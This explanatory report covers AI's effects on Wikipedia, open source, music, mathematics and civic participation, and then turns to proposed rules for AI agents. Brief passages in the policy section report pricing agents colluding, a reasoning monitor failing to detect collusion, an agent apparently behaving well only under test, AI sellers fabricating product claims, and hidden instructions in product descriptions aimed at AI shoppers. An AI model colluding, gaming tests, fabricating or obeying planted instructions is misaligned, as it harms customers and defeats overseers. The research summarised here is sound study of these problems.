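The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. If that ratio held, losing 5% of readers would eventually mean losing almost 14,000 editors. The real loss is probably smaller, because AI mostly replaces quick visits by people who want one fact, and few of them would have become editors.

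Editor numbers were also falling long before chatbots could have had any effect. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* that editing on English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, some fifteen years before ChatGPT's release. Work on the site's rules shrank especially fast. The share of editing sessions that included a contribution to discussions about policies and projects fell from 67% in 2011 to 25% in 2025.

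When ChatGPT appeared, edits to policy and project pages immediately fell by 22% relative to article edits, but Reeves and colleagues found no lasting change in the trend. Because they used article editing as their baseline, they can't say whether ChatGPT reduced article editing itself.

According to Henner, new registrations across all Wikimedia projects fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose 37%. Bots probably made some of those extra edits. In June 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2026), reported that English Wikipedia had reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors. Wikipedia has lost part of its audience and many potential recruits, but there is little sign yet that its volunteers are producing less. The more serious risk is that nobody will replace the experienced editors when they stop.

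AI can also take up the time of those who remain. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarises research showing that language models make complicated editing tasks easier to attempt, but editors still have to check the results. A newcomer can produce a plausible article in a minute, and someone else may then need an hour to find out which of its sources exist. English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block AI-generated content, after long and sometimes heated discussions.

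### Questions that nobody asks in public

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, shows a clearer loss. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites. The number of questions had already been declining for years, but because the 25% fall is measured against similar sites, a general loss of interest in such sites is unlikely to explain it.

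Programmers stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow because chatbots answered faster and didn't criticise them for posting duplicates. This benefits the programmers, but their questions also used to produce public answers that helped others with the same problem, and chatbot conversations are private. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the missing posts were not just duplicates and beginners' questions, so the public record has probably lost some useful material.

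AI does not always draw people away from a community. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another team's finding that comments and commenters increased in Reddit communities after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. These summaries often cite and link to Reddit, which seldom appeared near the top of ordinary search results, so it had more to gain from them than Wikipedia did. Reddit also offers arguments and company, which are harder for a summary to replace than facts.

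### Could AI agents kill open-source software?

Open-source software is code that anybody may use, copy and change. Koren and colleagues study what happens to it under "vibe coding", where a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, largely from open-source packages that the person may never hear of. Their economic model works like this:

1. A developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will turn out to be.
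2. The developer then releases it if the expected reward from users exceeds the cost of documenting and maintaining it.
3. Each user picks a package and uses it either directly or through an AI agent.
4. Only direct users reward the developer, for example by seeing an advert for a paid version in the documentation or by adding to the developer's reputation.

AI encourages developers by making new software cheaper to build, but it also discourages them by reducing the number of direct users. If 70% of use goes through agents, building costs fall by about 12%, while the average reward per user falls by 70%. Koren and colleagues calculate that developers would start fewer projects if the reward fell by more than about 11%.

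The table gives results calculated from the model's formulas with 70% AI use and Koren and colleagues' preferred values. In the middle column, developers use AI but users still deal with packages directly.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users rely on AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects released | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of released projects | +5% | −5% |
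| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The last column is alarming, but it depends heavily on the assumption that all rewards come from direct users. Many people write open-source code because an employer needs it, because they need it themselves or because they enjoy it. Koren and colleagues also consider rewards that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. If agents' users contributed nothing, these rewards would have to make up at least 84% of the total for projects to keep starting at the old rate.

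Another objection is that the model holds the cost of releasing a package fixed. The number of released projects in the model depends on the reward per user divided by this cost, so if AI also cut the work of documentation and maintenance by 70%, as many projects would be released as before. That would be a very large reduction, and AI has added to the work in some places. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop". Volunteers spent hours checking reported flaws that did not exist.

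Koren and colleagues' main real-world example is Tailwind CSS, a free tool for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023, although the tool was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down close to 80%. The company behind it sells ready-made designs, which people used to discover while reading the documentation. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so lost visits may not be the only cause. An AI model that can design a web page also competes with the designs themselves.

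Tailwind has clearly lost income, but that doesn't show that programmers are giving up on free software. Uploads of code to public sites are still rising, even if much of that code is never used. For now, the evidence fits the middle column of the table better than the last. That may change as more people who can't program start building software with agents, because they have no reason to read documentation.

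### A flood of songs with few listeners

On the French streaming service Deezer, AI-generated songs made up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. Deezer, which uses software to detect these songs, reported in November 2025 that it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new uploads. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Deezer also judged that up to 70% of their plays were fraudulent, so genuine listening to them may have been as low as 0.15% of the total. These figures are a year old and cover one service, and Deezer's software may miss some AI songs.

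The fraud works because many streaming services pool subscription money and divide it according to plays. Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 100 million real plays, so each play earns a cent. If somebody uploads 10,000 AI songs and has bots play each one 100 times, the extra million plays would take about $9,900 from the pool. No song would be popular enough to attract attention. Like the token commands on Moltbook, these songs can earn money without a human audience, as long as the service fails to catch the fake plays.

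Undetected fraud takes income from musicians. Deezer says it withholds royalties from fraudulent plays and keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations, which should limit how much income and audience musicians lose. AI music released without any fraud could eventually do more damage, particularly to people who write background music for adverts and videos, because their buyers may not care who composed it. None of Deezer's figures shows that people are writing or recording fewer songs.

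### Solving problems and understanding them

Mathematicians have made the most direct complaint that AI companies are pursuing the wrong measure. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm the field by pushing to solve famous ones as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

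This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a score leaves out something people value. A company gets attention when its AI solves a famous problem, but almost none when its AI explains an old theorem more clearly. Mathematicians also value what they learn while looking for a proof. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem led to important ideas in algebra more than a century before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. If an AI system had proved the theorem in 1840, people might have had less reason to develop those ideas.

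There is also a strong case that creative work and shared knowledge are not losing ground. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof also establishes the many theorems that mathematicians had already shown to follow from the hypothesis. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first version ran to 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann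 Hypothesis*, 2026).

AI's mathematical results do not seem to be mostly curiosities, either. *Quantifying the Mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. Counterexamples, which refute a conjecture with a single case and often explain little, made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't measure understanding, though. A better sign of it would be whether mathematicians use methods from the AI proofs on their own problems.

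Many of the people who would do that think their chances of a career in the field are shrinking. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may be worse now. But worried people may have been more likely to respond.

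The survey measured expected careers, not how much mathematics people do. People who leave universities can still enjoy proving theorems in the evening, but understanding the hardest work takes years of full-time study, which few can afford without a salary. If many of the 70% leave, mathematics could have far more proofs and fewer people able to follow them, which is close to what the medallists fear.

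### New creators and paying customers

Cheaper tools also let more people create. Somebody who can't play an instrument can now make a song for a friend's birthday, and a football club's treasurer can build an app to track who has paid. Reeves and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes it easier for new editors to join Wikipedia, although it also raises the standard others expect of them. Upload counts don't distinguish these people from fraudsters, so they can understate the benefit as well as exaggerate the harm.

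Commerce can also support art. Shakespeare owned a share in his theatre company, so he made money when its plays sold tickets. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998) that markets have supported a wide range of art, partly by giving artists many possible buyers so they don't have to please a single patron. AI agents could help in the same way by finding the 200 people in the world who would pay for a particular composer's organ music.

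Commerce's past support for art is also a reason to take lost income seriously. A songwriter who loses half her royalties may take a second job and have fewer evenings left for writing. Lost income reduces creative work sooner when the work is expensive to produce. Poets can go on for years without pay or many readers because a poem requires little besides time. Investigative reporting requires wages and sometimes lawyers, so it may stop within months of the money running out. Wikipedia is free to read and its editors contribute only their time, but its articles go out of date, so it needs new volunteers for as long as people want to use it.

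## Is civic life losing ground?

A reporter who covers council meetings provides one civic good, reliable information about public affairs. Another is public consultation, in which officials ask residents for their views before making a decision. In deliberation, residents also hear each other's reasons and may change their minds. Voluntary association covers what people organise for themselves, such as a youth club or a flood rescue team.

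When AI harms a civic goal, the harm counts as displacement here only if the motive is money, attention or visibility. Someone who fakes a news report for advertising income meets that test, but a party or foreign government that fakes the same report to win votes does not, even if the harm is identical. A company that lobbies against a costly rule falls in between, because it wants to influence a public decision for a commercial reason.

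### Political news made for advertising income

The clearest commercial cases are on YouTube, which shares advertising income with popular channels. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a network of about a dozen channels on which actors read formulaic scripts, apparently written with AI. The scripts mostly attacked Democratic politicians, and the videos had more than 45 million views. Virelox Media, a company linked to several of the channels, had advertised for hosts at $26 a video. One video was titled with a claim that New York's mayor was panicking over hotel closures, but nothing in the video supported this.

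Money seems to have mattered more to the network than politics. One host attacked President Trump on a channel that stopped posting in May 2026, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later he was complaining about Democrats on a pro-Trump channel. Somebody trying to win an election would be unlikely to change sides when the audience shrank. Virelox denies any link to the second channel and says it takes no money from campaigns or political sponsors. TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that YouTube has since closed 20 channels in the network.

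Similar channels in Britain published over 56,000 videos and had nearly 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools enable large-scale monetisation of political misinformation in the UK*. Many made false claims about the prime minister, Keir Starmer, including that he had been arrested. Researchers at Reset Tech linked most of the channels to creators seeking advertising income rather than to foreign governments.

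Motives are less clear in other cases. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine with invented attacks. Adverts ran on the videos, but the researchers could not tell whether the channels' owners received any of the money. One channel had more than half of the views, and the total may include videos from before the switch to AI content, since some channels had opened years earlier.

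NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, had found more than 3,000 "AI content farms" by March 2026, meaning websites that publish large amounts of AI-written news without saying so. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that the number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Some of the sites exist to sell adverts and others to spread propaganda, and the total does not separate them.

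None of these figures shows that people now watch less real news. A viewer may watch a fake report in addition to the real news, or instead of a film. YouTube could find out by checking what former viewers of the closed channels watched next. If they went back to ordinary news, the fake reports had probably been drawing viewers away from it.

Small towns may escape most of the fakes because they have too few viewers. If a video earns $5 in advertising per 1,000 views, it needs 5,200 views to cover an actor's $26 fee. A video about the school budget is unlikely to get that many in a town of 8,000 people. A fully automated video could break even with far fewer views, but one about a national scandal would still earn more. Losing advertising income to AI summaries is probably a greater danger to local news than the fakes are.

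### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against charging fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 opposing emails had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertised an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

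The campaign was certainly paid for, but nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote the emails, so the headline goes further than the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign, although the company does offer clients AI tools that personalise messages.

Nobody knows how many of the emails were genuine. The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. At that reply rate, staff would have to contact roughly 13,000 people to estimate the share to within five percentage points. Making every sender click a confirmation link would be much easier.

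Some people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and the rules would have passed if two board members had switched their votes. But the board might well have voted the same way without the emails. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost of new equipment.

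A commercial motive is plausible but unproven. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed results and met its targets early. A firm that has promised a certain number of emails has little reason to check whether the senders understand the proposal. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this of any contractor paid a bonus for volume, whether or not it used AI.

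Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments opposing air-quality rules that were submitted in their names. An industry association ran that campaign, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that campaigns on the other side. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

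People can inflate a comment count without AI. Until September 2026, anybody who attached a file to a comment on the US government's consultation website could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000.

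Federal agencies have some protection against being swayed by the number of comments they receive, because the law does not require them to consider it. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, explain that agencies must instead look at the substance of each distinct argument. A local board may be easier to sway with numbers, particularly if its members face elections. It may also have nobody to check 20,000 emails.

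### When anyone can write a good complaint

Most people who use AI to write to officials want a benefit, a refund or an answer, and are not campaigning. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. In nearly all 84 surges, people generated text with AI and submitted it themselves, so these cases provide little evidence about agents that handle the whole process.

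Schmitz and colleagues do not say how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. They found that most people were acting in good faith. Part of the rise is probably good news, because a tenant who could never have written a formal complaint now can. Long before today's AI, Boston introduced an app for requesting city services and reports rose by 33%, presumably because residents had noticed problems but not bothered to report them.

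Whether more requests help a town depends on their purpose. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) distinguishes requests that mainly help one person, such as benefit claims, from those that also help others, such as pothole reports. In a third group, such as planning disputes, one person can succeed only if another loses. Making it easier to object to new housing may give existing residents more of a voice but make it harder for people who need homes to find them.

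Letters to officials also become a weaker signal, as cover letters did for employers. If an agent can write a resident's letter in seconds, officials learn less about how strongly people feel, even when every sender is real. But well-funded groups could always pay professionals to write for them, so a free drafting tool helps a tenants' group with no staff more than a company that already employs lobbyists.

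Some of the worst civic effects may come from governments' attempts to cope. Schmitz and colleagues found that officials had made participation more expensive or laborious in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to one consultation from certain internet addresses, and officials in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees deter low-income residents more than they deter companies, including those that file claims in bulk for a share of the payout. Identity checks and simple forms would exclude fewer people, but they take longer to introduce.

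### Can AI help people find common ground?

The best-known attempt to use AI for deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
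2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-voting rule picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write and select a revised one.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave them more weight. The results are encouraging, but several of the system's developers helped write the 2026 paper. The groups also spent only about 15 minutes on each question and did not have to settle a budget. People who must live with a decision may be less willing to compromise.

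The machine also has a measured objective, which is how much people will endorse a statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the researcher Volpe, who objects that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation because people should be free to reason their way to disagreement. A council would learn more about a proposed school closure from two clear statements of opposing views than from one vague statement everybody could sign.

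Cities have begun to use AI to read what residents write. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg also warns that summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 people worry about how a transit plan will affect one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put their concern under a general heading or leave it out. Residents could catch some of these mistakes if the city showed them how the software had classified their comments.

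Using AI in public discussions may discourage people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. People were less interested in joining when AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. The effect was weaker among those who thought AI benefits society, so AI could change who takes part as well as how many people do. But respondents only read descriptions, and some might change their minds after taking part in a discussion that used AI.

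This is one of the few measured effects of AI on citizens' willingness to take part, and it does not depend on a profit motive, so a city that chooses AI for civic reasons may still lose participants. Commercial motives could add to the problem if a vendor designed a city's forum to maximise engagement. Milli and colleagues' findings about angry political posts on Twitter give some reason to worry about that, but their study did not cover public consultations.

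A more ambitious proposal is to let agents deliberate for people. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators save organisers work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. An AI representative could do this for a nurse on night shifts who would otherwise have no say. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that people gain from deliberating themselves, because citizens' assemblies build abilities, such as reasoning with people who disagree, that weaken without practice.

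Agents can help or weaken civic participation, depending on the task. An agent that finds the relevant page of the budget or translates a neighbour's speech helps a resident take part. One that negotiates and votes for the resident may represent their existing opinion well, but the resident never hears the arguments that might have changed it. People would also find it harder to accept losing a vote if nobody could explain how hundreds of agents had reached the result.

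### Clubs, volunteers and missing records

The evidence is weakest for voluntary association, and there is no good evidence yet that profit-seeking AI has reduced club membership or volunteering hours. A fall in either would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because Americans were leaving many kinds of civic group for decades before AI agents existed. Agents could help by taking over bookkeeping and scheduling, which few people join a club to do. They could also reduce the need to ask neighbours for help, which is how some friendships and clubs begin.

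The evidence on the other civic goods has the same gap. Researchers have counted fake videos, emails and complaints, but they have not followed the same communities for long enough to see whether people withdraw from civic life. El and Zou's simulated elections involved no real voters, and a session with the Habermas Machine lasts only minutes.

A better study would follow several hundred towns for at least five years. Each year, researchers would record turnout in local elections, attendance at council meetings, hours of volunteering and the number of different people who comment on proposals. They would also test a random sample of residents on the local budget. Researchers would choose at random which councils let agents submit comments from the start and which wait two years. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of opening consultations to agents, but not the effect of the agents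 that residents in every town already use elsewhere.

The study should also record how often officials change a proposal after a consultation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will need their citizens less, in which case meetings could stay full but lose their influence. Researchers would also need to ask people why they stopped coming. Those who left because an agent now sends them a good summary have lost less than those who left because they thought their views would be overlooked among 20,000 emails.

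## Which rules on agents and platforms could protect other goals?

Lawmakers and researchers are proposing rules for AI agents before anyone has good measurements of how agents affect civic life. Most proposals address narrower problems, such as an assistant that secretly favours its maker or a seller that lies about its goods, and would help civic or creative goals only as a side effect.

| Proposal | What it would interrupt | Legal status in December 2026 |
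|---|---|---|
| Agents owe loyalty to their users | Platforms steering people through agents | Bill in a US Senate committee |
| Pricing agents need a certificate | High prices without any explicit agreement | Research proposal |
| Dishonest sellers lose reputation | Profit from false claims | Marketplaces can adopt it themselves |
| Limits on addictive design and targeted adverts | Rewards for taking up people's time | Proposed EU law |
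| Feeds favour posts that opposing groups both like | Rewards for angry posts | Mostly voluntary |
| Some spaces exclude commercial agents | Sales posts crowding out other posts | Small forums can usually decide |
| Developers train agents on richer values | Scores that leave things out | Research proposal |

### Agents that work for the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* defines an "agent advocate" as an agent that a user controls and that acts only in that user's interests. It might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where no platform could watch it. An advocate could read a neighbourhood forum and bring back a notice about a budget meeting without the adverts, which a platform's agent would have a reason to include.

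An advocate is of little use if websites lock it out. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe an arms race in which websites block automated visitors and developers find ways round the blocks. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles instead:

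- Delegation: people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.
- Transparency: agents should identify their purpose and their principal, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
- Proportional restriction: platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

Under these principles, a forum with too many adverts would try limiting posts per resident before it banned agents. Transparency would also help the user's neighbours, who would know when they were dealing with an agent. The case for the principles is an argument about incentives, which a trial could test by giving some residents advocates and others platform agents.

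In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office published a draft bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, that would put much of this into US law. Online services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let users appoint an agent, and give that agent access on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or use the user's data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties.

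Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent is loyal. Developers cannot produce reliable records of why an agent did something, and a mistake about what a user wants can look just like favouritism. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misreads an instruction and books a much more expensive hotel than its user expected.

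Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee the same day. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Loyal agents can still harm other people

The duties in Warner's draft protect only an agent's user, so agents can meet them and still make it harder for other people to be heard. Suppose a council asks residents about a new bus route, and 300 of them have perfectly loyal agents. Each agent writes the ten-page objection most likely to help its user. The council receives 3,000 pages, and residents without agents struggle to get a hearing. The draft lets platforms cut off agents that repeatedly help with fraud, but these agents haven't helped with any.

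Loyal agents could also add to news sites' loss of advertising income. Warner's draft lets large platforms charge agents for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving them access. If a page earns 1.5 cents per visit from adverts and costs a hundredth of a cent to serve, the fee would replace very little of the lost income. The draft doesn't cover local news sites because they are too small, so they could still set their own prices or block agents.

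Duties like those of human professionals could be a partial remedy. A lawyer owes loyalty to a client but may not knowingly give a court false evidence. A similar duty could forbid agents to lie to the people they deal with or to evade limits that apply to everyone. It would not make a resident's agent give weight to other people's bus routes, and residents would probably not want an agent that put other people's routes first. The council would still need its own limit on the length or number of responses.

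### Tests for agents that set prices

Vending agents sometimes arranged cartels by email, but sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on collusion among AI agents, argues that agents that reason before acting should need a certificate to make decisions in real markets. In its main experiment, two copies of a small DeepSeek model sold similar products that cost $1 each to supply. Full competition would have produced a price of $1.47, and a perfect cartel would have charged about $1.93.

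| What the researchers did | Average price | Share of a perfect cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Also told them to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Adjusted the model's internal calculations to favour competition | $1.49 | 1% |

Instructing the agents to avoid collusion made customers pay more, and the agents priced so badly that sellers earned less too. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, responded better to such instructions. Reading the agents' reasoning did not help to detect collusion. Another model that read it estimated the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% whether the agents were competing hard or colluding heavily.

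*Position* therefore proposes certifying agents through tests that judge them by the prices and profits they achieve. The tests would stay secret and change often, and each agent would face a variety of rivals. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining the model would void the certificate.

An agent might still recognise the test and behave well only until it passes, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour in the vending tests suggested that this worry is realistic. Frequent retesting could also cost a small shop more than the agent saves it. A market with two identical sellers may exaggerate collusion, because agents that differ seem to collude less.

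California's AB 325, a more modest law in force since January 2026, makes it easier to bring a price-fixing case without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

Certificates of this kind would protect customers' money, which has little to do with most civic and creative goals. But a certificate could also cover those goals if it included a test like the one with the vending machine whose screen shows either town notices or adverts.

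### Making lies expensive

Online marketplaces usually cannot check whether a jacket is waterproof, but they can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty based only on complaints and tested it in a simulation where AI sellers wrote listings for real products in crowded categories.

Telling the sellers to be honest did not work. Under competitive pressure, they made up between 63% and 80% of the features they added to listings, and six different wordings of the instruction all left the rate high. This is discouraging for the idea that an extra sentence about honesty would fix the vending agents, although Yang and colleagues used older or smaller models. The penalty lowers a seller's reputation as follows:

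*Loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)*

Here *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. A seller with a complaint rate below 7.5% loses nothing, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. At 17.5%, the penalty applies to the extra ten percentage points, and a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. The larger penalty for trusted sellers makes up for buyers' tendency to check them less carefully.

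Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that made no allowance for mistaken complaints. Liars lost customers but lied almost as much as before. They changed only when their software also reminded them to reconsider their actions after their reputation fell, and kept that reminder in memory. Fabrication then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The reminder has to run inside the seller's own agent, so a marketplace would need sellers to install it.

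A marketplace could adopt the penalty without a new law, and consumer law in the US and the EU already bans false claims about products. But the penalty fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Few people complain about a notice they never saw, so the penalty is a poor tool for most civic harms.

### Adverts and addictive design

Truthful agents and feeds can still take up people's evenings. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would make this less profitable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that users would get an off switch for addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding parts.

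The proposal would also ban websites and apps designed in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread breaches.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, objects that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do.

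An off switch for addictive features can help people who want one. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave Americans an app for limiting their own phone use, and their time on social media and similar apps fell by about 16%. But the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and fewer people would find a switch deep in a menu. Users would have less to do if platforms turned addictive features off by default.

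Spending less time online may not help civic life. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The participants spent more time with friends and family and became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

The proposal is weaker on advertising. The Commission dropped a broad ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment had preferred one. The narrower ban that remains would cover adverts targeted through profiling if the company is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, or if the targeting uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. People tell chatbots a great deal about their health and politics, so this could affect assistants more than shops.

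Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it is also unclear how well the proposal would deal with AI agents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the proposal would ban tricks such as falsely claiming that a product has almost sold out. But scarcity tags did nothing to attract AI shoppers in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. Sellers who want to influence agents are more likely to hide instructions in a product description, and a ban on manipulating consumers may not cover text that manipulates their software.

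A simpler rule for assistants would stop payments from influencing their answers. OpenAI already chooses to separate ChatGPT's adverts from its answers, and a law could require this. The law could also forbid developers from training or selecting models to increase advertising revenue. Stricter limits on adverts might leave people who cannot afford a subscription with a worse assistant, because adverts help pay for the free version of ChatGPT.

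The European Parliament and the EU's national governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Its rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, so no company will have to follow them before late 2027.

### Ranking posts by agreement

A platform could also change what its feed rewards. On the social network X, Community Notes lets volunteers add notes giving context to misleading posts. It shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Suppose three-quarters of raters are on one political side. A note approved by 95% of that side and 15% of the other has 75% approval overall, while a note approved by 65% of each side has 65%. A simple vote would favour the first note, but a system that rewards agreement across groups would favour the second.

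In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cut later reposts of a misleading post by about 46%. Reposts over the post's whole life fell by only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

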